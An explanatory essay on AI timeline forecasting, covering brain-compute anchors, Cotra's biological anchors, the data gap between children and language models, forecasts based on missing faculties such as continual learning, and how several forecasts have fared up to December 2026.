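Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain implies a lifetime total of 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP. In Epoch AI's list, the first model trained with more than 10²² FLOP was Nvidia's Megatron-LM in September 2019, the first above 10²⁴ was Google's FLAN 137B in September 2021, and the first above 10²⁶ was Grok 3 in 2025. The compute used to train a single model therefore first exceeded the brain's lifetime total between 2019 and 2025, and neuroscience can't yet narrow that range.

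In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, though companies publish few of these figures and there may have been larger ones. Some strong models use less computation. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less than GPT-4.5. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took under 10²⁶ FLOP to train, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). In a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning. One reply points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could be exceptions.

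### Biological anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind came from Ajeya Cotra, who worked with Carlsmith at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The "anchors" are guesses, based on biology, about how much computation the training would take. Cotra gave each a weight:

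| Anchor | Assumption about training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | It takes about as much computation as a brain does while growing up | 5% |
| Short horizon | The model runs at about the brain's speed, and each training example lasts seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, but each example lasts hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, but each example lasts weeks to years | 15% |
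| Genome | The model has about as many weights as the human genome has bytes, and each example lasts years | 10% |
| Evolution | It takes as much computation as all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that all these figures were too low.

The horizon is how long a model must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback at once, whereas one learning to run a company might get none for a year. A model that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and needs 10¹⁴ examples would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train if each example lasts one second, about 10³⁴ if each lasts a day, and about 3 × 10³⁶ if each lasts a year.

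For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that all the animals alive at one time performed a combined 10²⁵ FLOP/s or so, nearly all in tiny creatures such as worms. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives 10⁴⁵. Both figures are far more compute than anyone can buy today.

Cotra turned the anchors into a date in three steps:

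1. She combined them into one spread of possible requirements, using the weights.
2. For each future year, she estimated how much computation the largest project could afford. This depended on how much companies would spend, how cheap chips would be, and how far better algorithms would stretch each FLOP.
3. The chance of affordable transformative AI by a given year was the share of the spread that such a project could cover.

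That share reached 50% in 2052, the original median, with a range from 2036 to 2100. By 2022, Cotra's own median had moved to 2040.

### The input that was most wrong

Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the error in Cotra's forecast to an underestimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but later data from Epoch AI suggest that their efficiency tripled annually. Over five years, each FLOP would become 3.7 times as effective at the first rate and 243 times as effective at the second.

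Cotra's main evidence for how fast algorithms improve was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of programs that classify images. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match AlexNet, a famous program from 2012, halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not work directly on a task that no system could yet do. Later research found that efficiency instead improves faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to discover, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

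Smaller errors added to this one. Her estimates of spending and chip prices were fairly close, but she left out the trend towards longer training runs. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra expected the combined effect of more computation and better algorithms to grow 3.6-fold each year, when it really grew 10.7-fold. If growth is constant, the waiting time is:

years = log(computation needed / computation available) / log(yearly growth)

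Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020. Reaching 10³⁵ FLOP, a trillion times as much, would take until 2042 at the lower rate and 2032 at the higher one. Cotra's date was later than 2042 partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly once it became a noticeable share of the economy.

By the same formula, the forecast date depends little on the estimate of the brain's compute. Carlsmith's range spans a factor of 10,000, but moving from one end to the other changes the date by only about seven years at the lower growth rate and four at the higher one. Astral Codex Ten likewise found that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result.

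Others have since revised the calculation. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's newer figures into Davidson's model and got 2030. That is much closer to what many forecasters now expect, but it doesn't confirm the anchors, because nobody knows yet how much computation transformative AI takes. The lifetime anchor already looks too low, since several models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by the end of 2022 without transforming the economy.

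In the Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, defended using the method to set limits on when transformative AI could arrive rather than to predict a date. The method may still prove useful as a limit on how late that could be. It did worse as a limit on how early, since it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those in today's typical forecasts. The researcher Marius Hobbhahn had warned that the method was overconfident because it used single values for uncertain inputs such as algorithmic progress.

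### Words heard and tokens read

Training the largest models takes far more computation than a human brain performs in a lifetime, but people need much less data. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole* assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to about 200 million words over 18 years at 16 waking hours a day. Developers train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. At 20 trillion tokens, a model trains on about 100,000 times as much data as the person receives.

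Part of the difference is a tradeoff between data and computation. By age 18, a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s has done about 6 × 10²³ operations, or 3 × 10¹⁵ for each word heard or read. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP on 20 trillion tokens uses 5 × 10¹² FLOP per token, about 600 times less. Most of the brain's computation has nothing to do with words, though, because the brain also handles vision, movement and balance.

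### A better algorithm or a richer childhood

The Dwarkesh Podcast takes the gap as a sign that models learn inefficiently and have barely improved at it. A student might practise a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in reinforcement learning may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. On this view, models have improved mostly because companies pay experts to produce more and better examples. As evidence, the podcast notes that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Rivals can copy data by questioning a public model, but they can't copy its training methods that way. The short lag is not decisive evidence, however, because staff who change jobs can take training methods with them.

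This gap is compatible with the finding that algorithms triple in efficiency each year. That figure measures the fall in computation needed to reach the same performance, which can also come from better training data. Models could therefore need far less computation than before and still need as much text. The gap also fits Steven Byrnes's claim that the brain uses a learning algorithm nobody has discovered.

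The other explanation is that counting words leaves out most of what a child learns from. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours. If the two optic nerves carry 20 megabytes a second, the child has received about 10¹⁵ bytes, roughly 50 times as much data as the text used to train the largest models of the time.

Much of that input is repetitive, because a wall looks the same from one second to the next. Blind children also count against this explanation. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman (1985) found that they learn language much as sighted children do, and even come to use words such as "look" sensibly. They still have touch, hearing and other people to learn from, so this shows only that vision can't explain most of the gap.

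Evolution may instead have supplied some of the missing data. But the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes (three billion letters at two bits each). That is far too little to set the strength of each of 10¹⁴ synapses, though enough for rough wiring, drives and learning rules. If evolution explains the gap, much of its contribution may be a better learning algorithm, and the two explanations partly overlap.

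Different explanations for why children need less data than AI models lead to different forecasts. If the gap is due to an undiscovered algorithm, the need for data could fall suddenly when someone finds it. If it is due to children's sensory experience, models should improve gradually as developers train them on more video and robot data. If evolution gave children a head start, a fairer test would count the examples that an already trained model needs to learn something new, since its training on text may partly play the role that evolution played for the child.

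### Training on a childhood's worth of text

Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to train the best language model on no more than 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear by the age of 13. The first year's winning models scored higher on the contest's tests of grammar and fairly simple language understanding than some models trained on trillions of words. Many teams tried giving their models easy text first, as parents do with children, but this mostly didn't help.

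The 2024 contest is relevant to the sensory explanation because teams could also train on captioned images. No team beat the organisers' baseline models in that category. Across the contest, models trained with more compute tended to do better, though the amount of data was capped.

Konwoo Kim and colleagues (2025) studied how far extra computation can replace data. They used 200 million tokens, close to the podcast's figure for a whole childhood. They trained larger models on the same text many times, with strong penalties on large weights to discourage memorisation, and averaged the predictions of several models. They estimated that, with unlimited computation, this approach would perform as well as a standard method given about five times as much text. That gain is real but small compared with a gap of at least 50,000-fold.

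Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a model on data closer to a child's experience, 61 hours of video and speech from a camera worn by one baby between the ages of 6 and 25 months. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, the model chose the matching picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

These experiments show that a model can learn a good deal of grammar from a human-sized amount of text, and some word meanings from a baby's view of the world. None of them produced a model that can reason or write programs like an educated adult, so they leave most of the gap unexplained.

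### What a compute threshold can show

If a model fails after passing a brain-based threshold, a lack of computation is a less likely cause. Passing the threshold does not show which faculties the model has, because the threshold measures only the number of operations, not how they are organised. GPT-4's training used as much computation as a human brain performs in 21 lifetimes, yet the model scored zero for storing new memories in *A Definition of AGI*. Ten times as much training of the same kind would not have changed that score, because the model's weights would still have been fixed after release.

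New abilities can also appear without much change in the basic model. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss (the loss after initial training on text), IT之家 reports. But o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason, scored 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than either but scored 137, below o1. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss can predict a model's strength after pretraining but does not reflect what reinforcement learning adds.

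According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, nobody knew in advance which abilities would come at which level of loss, even within pretraining. A count of operations measures learning less directly than loss does, so it should predict particular abilities less well.

A model trained with less compute than a brain-based threshold may still be able to do a task, because Carlsmith estimated how much compute would be enough, and a better design may need less. A forecaster can use these estimates to judge when developers could afford a brain-sized training run. The forecaster still has to examine how the resulting model stores new information, and test it, to judge whether it will remember last week's work.

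## Forecasts based on missing faculties and their results so far

Most forecasts that are based on a missing faculty and give a date come due between 2028 and 2035, so few have a final result, and the early evidence is mixed. In December 2026, language models still could not learn a job the way people do, as the forecasters had expected. But without that ability they had completed software tasks that take people a day, and one had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

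### Forecasts from 2017 and 2023

In 2017 Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman argued in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* that such machines would need an intuitive grasp of physics and people's minds, models of cause and effect, concepts they can recombine, the ability to learn how to learn, and a way to do all this quickly. Their main example was the Atari game *Frostbite*, in which a player builds an igloo while jumping between ice floes. A DeepMind network had practised for about 924 hours, almost 500 times as long as a professional player, and still scored less than a tenth as much.

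Lake and colleagues gave no date. They also left open whether developers should build the ingredients in or let a network learn them, and later work favoured learning. In 2021 the program EfficientZero learned a model of each Atari game it played and used the model to plan. After two hours of play per game, its median score across 26 games was slightly above the human level, though on *Frostbite* it reached only about 7% of the human score. In 2023 Lake and Marco Baroni trained an ordinary neural network on many small invented languages, and it learned to combine new words about as systematically as people do.

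AI models have been slower to acquire intuitive physics. Khoja and Hiscott noted in 2025 that the best models did only slightly better than chance on IntPhys 2, a Meta test in which models judge whether the events in a video are physically plausible.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in an October 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that models lacked episodic memory. He compared the context window to working memory and the weights to the cortex, and said that models had nothing in between for learning specific things quickly. He thought researchers could fix this within a few years, and gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028.

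Legg based that date on the growth of computing power and data, not on the gap in memory, and had given roughly the same date for more than a decade. If AGI does arrive by 2028, it will be better evidence for extrapolating trends than for his diagnosis of what was missing.

### Learning on the job

Patel argued for later dates because models lack a faculty, continual learning. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he wrote that he had spent over a hundred hours building small tools to help produce his show. He concluded that big companies were slow to use language models because the models lacked basic abilities, above all continual learning, not because managers were stodgy. He compared working with a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom gets one try and leaves notes for the next. He gave even odds that AI could do a small business's taxes from start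 to finish by 2028, and that it would learn any office job as easily as a person by 2032.

Miessler, in *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, replied that these limits exist only for people who are not fully using the technology, and that a hundred hours of tinkering is too little. This could explain one podcaster's trouble, but it is less likely to explain a result from November 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the work of Epoch AI, whose staff evaluate models for a living. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Poor memory was not necessarily the cause, because a model can fail at office work for many other reasons.

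Zvi Mowshowitz gave a different reply in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, writing that once he has worked out how to make an AI do something, the problem is solved. For example, a person who sets up a weekly report only has to work out how to do it once, and the model doesn't need to learn anything afterwards. This argument works best for tasks that stay the same.

In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel added an argument based on AI companies' spending. The companies were paying for practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. But a company that expects models to teach themselves in two years can still earn money from an Excel skill in the meantime, so the spending is weak evidence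 about when AGI will arrive.

That month, Patel also wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that AI companies would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, and that reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years. Anthropic's "dreaming" process, released in May 2026, roughly fits the first prediction, although it edits an agent's notes and does not change the model's weights.

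Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, was interviewed on the Dwarkesh Podcast in an episode titled *AGI is still a decade away*, released on 17 October 2025. He said that agents were not intelligent enough, handled images and computers poorly, and could not remember what a user told them. He thought these problems were "tractable" but difficult, and he based his ten-year estimate on intuition from about 15 years of watching the field.

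He also said that coding agents had been little help with his latest project. By January 2026, he wrote, agents did about 80% of his coding, up from 20% in November. They had become useful to him before anyone gave them the memory he had said they lacked. His estimate of a decade is still open, because it was about agents that could do an employee's whole job.

### Khoja's three categories

Khoja and Hiscott's essay appeared five days after Karpathy's interview and disputed his estimate. Adam Khoja had co-written *A Definition of AGI*, the paper that scored GPT-5 at 57%, and the essay asks how hard it would be to earn each of the missing points. It sorts advances into three categories:

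1. Business-as-usual engineering brings steady, incremental improvement.
2. A standard breakthrough is about as large as the one behind OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024.
3. A paradigm shift reshapes the field, as pretrained transformers did.

Khoja and Hiscott put nearly every gap in the first category and none in the third.

| Gap | Advance needed | Evidence in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
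| Visual reasoning | Business as usual | On part of a spatial test called SPACE, GPT-4o scored 43.8%, GPT-5 70.8% and people 88.9% |
| Intuitive physics | Business as usual | The best models did little better than chance on IntPhys 2 |
| Spatial memory | Business as usual | On a test called MindCube, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 59.7%, still below people |
| Hearing | Business as usual | A startup's voice models beat those of the largest companies |
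| Hallucination | Business as usual | Anthropic's models hallucinated far less than OpenAI's |
| Continual learning | Standard breakthrough | GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero |

The evidence is stronger for some rows than for others. On SPACE, models closed about 60% of the gap with human performance in the 15 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5. Models had made no such progress on IntPhys 2 to extrapolate from, and Khoja and Hiscott relied on the general tendency of better models to do better at everything.

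They also argued that most remaining reasoning errors were really errors of perception. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test made of visual patterns, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text. Models' scores had also fallen sharply when an engineer enlarged some grid puzzles without changing their logic, a difference a person would hardly notice.

Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. If none appears by the end of 2028, these figures imply a 60% chance of one in the following two years, because 30 of the remaining 50 percentage points fall in that period. In a later note on the essay, Khoja wrote that the newest models had made him more confident in the forecast.

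The forecast depends heavily on continual learning. A model with full marks in everything except long-term memory storage would score only 90%, so it would also need more than half of the storage points to pass 95%. Khoja was therefore giving at least even odds that, within about three years, developers would mostly solve the one problem he thought needed a breakthrough. The odds would be better if graders counted saved notes as memory, but *A Definition of AGI* does not count them.

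### Vision a year later

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test Google DeepMind published in November, is relevant to the first row of the table. In it, 18 models answered 544 elementary questions, some with pictures. In one question, the model must say how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

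The exam measures reliability, which an ordinary accuracy score can hide. If a model has a 97% chance of answering correctly on each independent attempt, its chance of getting four attempts in a row right is:

0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89

Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into 136 families of four close variants and gave each model repeated attempts. The five best models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, and they solved every family when one success in four attempts was enough. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across attempts and variants, so a typical top model made at least one error in about 19 of the 136 families. The weakest of the 18 models had a gap of 80 percentage points between the two measures.

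Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, but that share depends partly on how many questions involve pictures. Giving models more time to reason helped far less with perception than with text and symbols, which is better evidence of where the difficulty lies. A model that has misread the colours on a sign can't correct the mistake by reasoning longer from the wrong colours.

The results support Khoja and Hiscott's view that perception is the weaker part. They are also consistent with progress through ordinary engineering, since Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam over the previous six months. But a year of such engineering had not made basic vision reliable. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, from late 2025, scored 49.7 on simple visual tasks on which adults scored 94.1.

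The exam can't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models got wrong. They included an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts in May or June 2026, and if reviewers agreed that a failure would look absurd.

The recent evidence on spatial memory is less direct. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis tested nine models by having them control a simulated humanoid robot. According to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, all nine earned full marks for finding their way through a warehouse without moving any packages. But a robot with a camera can keep looking at its surroundings, whereas MindCube requires a model to keep track of a space it sees only partly.

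By December 2026, no breakthrough in continual learning as large as the first reasoning models had become public. The best system on Continual Learning Bench achieved about a quarter of the possible gain from experience. A breakthrough could still come in the two years left before the first date in Khoja's forecast, as OpenAI's reasoning models also arrived with little public warning.

### The forecasts scored

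A forecast of "50% by 2028" can't be judged right or wrong in 2026, so the verdicts below separate what has already happened from what is still open.

| Forecaster and date | Faculty named | Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake and colleagues, 2017 | Intuitive physics and psychology, causal models, recombining concepts, learning to learn | Machines need these to learn and think like people; no date | Networks learned some of them from data; physical intuition stayed weak | Useful as a list, but no date to score |
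| Legg, October 2023 | Episodic memory | Researchers can add it; 50% chance of AGI by 2028 | Agents search saved notes, but weights stay fixed | Open |
| Patel, June 2025 | Continual learning | Even odds of AI doing a business's taxes by 2028 and learning any office job by 2032 | Models fall short of an employee at real work | Right about the gap so far; dates open |
| Patel, December 2025 | Continual learning | A first version in 2026; human level in 5 to 10 more years | Anthropic automated the review of agents' notes | First part roughly right; second part open |
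| Karpathy, October 2025 | Continual learning, vision, computer use | About a decade to fix them all | Agents did most of his own coding within three months | Too pessimistic about usefulness; decade open |
| Khoja, October 2025 | Vision | Business-as-usual engineering is enough | Fast progress, but most elementary errors are visual | On course, not finished |
| Khoja, October 2025 | Spatial memory | Business-as-usual engineering is enough | Models navigate a simulated warehouse perfectly | Unclear |
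| Khoja, October 2025 | Continual learning | Needs a standard breakthrough | No such breakthrough in public | Open |
| Khoja, October 2025 | All ten abilities | Score above 95%: 50% by end of 2028, 80% by end of 2030 | GPT-5's 57% is still the latest published score | Open |

Seth Herd expected developers to add the missing faculties with scripts, but has since called his forecast largely wrong about speed and order. The forecasters in the table were better at identifying lasting weaknesses than at predicting what models could do despite them.

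### Software tasks that take a day

The amnesia argument implies that agents should do worse as work gets longer, because a model with fixed weights doesn't learn along the way as a person does. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete half of the software tasks that take skilled people about 14.5 hours. This 50% time horizon had an uncertainty range of 6 to 98 hours.

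METR's agents had no human-like memory for events. They began each task with fixed weights and no record of earlier tasks. They could run commands and read and write files, so an agent could save its work, run the program and look at any error messages. An agent that forgot why it had changed a line could reread the code.

This shows that a day's work on a self-contained task doesn't require continual learning. It is weaker evidence about a job, because the people whose completion times set METR's scale were also new to the material. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's maintainers to fix the same problems. At those ratios, a task that takes a newcomer 14.5 hours would take an experienced maintainer between about 50 minutes and three hours. The difference comes largely from what the maintainer has learned on the job, which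 is what Patel thinks models lack.

The test therefore refutes the claim that models can't do long tasks without a better memory, but not the narrower claim that an experienced employee has an advantage. Hong's finding about Epoch AI's own work is more relevant to that claim.

### Proofs of famous problems

Park, who calls hippocampal memory the cornerstone of AGI, expected models without it to struggle with complex reasoning and long projects. Solving a famous open problem requires both. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Kelly and colleagues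 describe the AI-assisted progress on that problem as formally verified.

A reported proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, followed on 20 November. Inc. Russia reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced the proof with Claude, and that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had completed a series of independent checks by 27 November. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language in which software checks every step.

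Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that the first version of the proof had 17.4 million lines and that Anthropic later used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Even at five tokens a line, the first version would take up 87 million tokens, more than 40 times the size of a 2-million-token context window. At any one time, most of the proof must therefore have been in files outside Claude's context window.

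Lean makes such files an unusually good substitute for memory. Once Lean has accepted a result, later steps can use it without anyone rereading its proof, and a false result can't get in and cause errors later. In Continual Learning Bench, by contrast, agents formed mistaken beliefs about a database and kept them. The proof also had a human co-author, who may have supplied some of the continuity that a model lacks.

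If Park counts the Lean files as a kind of explicit memory, his argument implies only that AI needs somewhere reliable to keep what it has worked out, not that it needs anything like a hippocampus.

The psychologist Gary Marcus could make a similar defence. He has long argued that neural networks need explicit symbols and rules alongside them. Todd reports that Marcus dismissed as "pure fantasy" a July 2025 prediction by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, that AI would soon make this kind of progress in mathematics. Marcus was wrong about the date, but a language model that works with a proof checker is close to the combination he recommends.

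Mathematics suits this arrangement better than most work. A theorem stays true, most of the relevant knowledge is in print, and the checker responds at once. A sales manager, by contrast, deals with customers who change their minds and don't share their reasons, and may wait months to learn whether a decision was right.

### Does a substitute count?

Khoja and Hiscott call long context windows a "capability contortion" that only hides the lack of long-term memory and is impractical over weeks or months. The usual reply is that employers pay for the work, so if an agent with a search tool does a task as well as a colleague with a good memory, the missing faculty is no longer a bottleneck for that task.

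A case from the robot test supports both sides. The models had trouble closing the robot's fingers around objects, and every successful attempt to put a box on a shelf involved pressing it between the palms instead. This workaround was enough for boxes but helped much less in the kitchen, where the nine models together got only five dishes into the rack in 90 trials and none put any laundry into the washing machine. A forecast based only on the boxes would have overestimated the robot's hands, and it would also have been wrong to conclude from the weak grip that the robot couldn't shelve boxes.

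Notes and long contexts can be judged in the same way, by how long they are enough. Suppose an office job produces 50,000 tokens of messages and documents a day. An agent with a context window of a million tokens can keep everything from the first 20 working days, or about a month. After a year of 250 working days, the record is 12.5 million tokens long, and the agent has to search it or rely on summaries. If Khoja and Hiscott are right, agents should keep up with a new colleague at first and then fall behind. They should still be level at the end of the year if the reply is right for this job.

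Both sides can also explain away evidence. A critic can dismiss any success that relied on notes as a contortion, and once a task is done, a defender can always name the tool that replaced the missing faculty. The defender's argument helps a forecaster only if someone specifies beforehand which tool will replace the faculty.

The same robot test shows that a substitute for a missing faculty can closely resemble human practice. Each model had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for itself before being tested in new rooms and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra then completed 61 of its 100 attempts. Every model had the practice runs, so the scores don't show how much the saved instructions helped.

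### Extrapolating trends instead

The main alternative is to ignore faculties and extend a line. If an agent's time horizon is h₀ now and doubles every d months, then after t months it will be:

h = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

METR's March 2025 study put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at about one hour. The horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and roughly every four months since 2024. Extending these trends by a year gives 3.3 hours at the slower rate and 8 hours at the faster one. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours, with an uncertainty range that includes 8 hours but not 3.3. Neither calculation included memory as a factor, yet the faster one came reasonably close to what agents could do.

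Many forecasters who used trends were still too cautious. Benjamin Todd, who wrote in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, scored his own and other people's predictions against what happened over the next 18 months.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
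| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that an agent completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (expert forecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd traces his errors to two habits. He placed many forecasts halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, but the faster trend continued. He also thought in percentage points when scores were growing by multiples. If a model's score doubles from 2% to 4%, the same improvement from 10% would take it to 20%, not 12%. Cotra's biological anchors forecast had made a similar error by assuming too low a rate of algorithmic progress.

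These results aren't a fair comparison of forecasting from trends and forecasting from missing faculties. Todd compares groups such as experts, the public and heads of AI companies, and doesn't sort them by which method they used. Most of the faculty forecasts also can't be checked for years, whereas benchmark forecasts take only a year or two.

One of Todd's successful predictions even fits the faculty view. Like most forecasters, he expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and there have been none. Patel would say that models without continual learning can't replace many workers, however well they do on tests. Another possible explanation is that companies are slow to reorganise. Benchmark trends can't settle which explanation is right, because few benchmark tasks depend on having spent months in the same job.

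In an interview covered by The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg defined minimal AGI as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically do, and gave it a 50% chance by 2028. He expected full AGI, which would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that in September 2026 Legg still thought it premature to say that AGI had arrived. The institute, which he helps to direct, acknowledged that current systems fail at some basic tasks but expected those gaps to close soon. In late November Legg raised his estimate of the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 to 65%.

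Inc. Russia links the change to that month's results in mathematics and physics. By Legg's definitions, though, such results are closer to full AGI than to minimal AGI, because very few people can prove a theorem. Nearly everyone can count the mugs that aren't steaming, so the errors in Humanity's First Exam are better evidence of how far away minimal AGI is.
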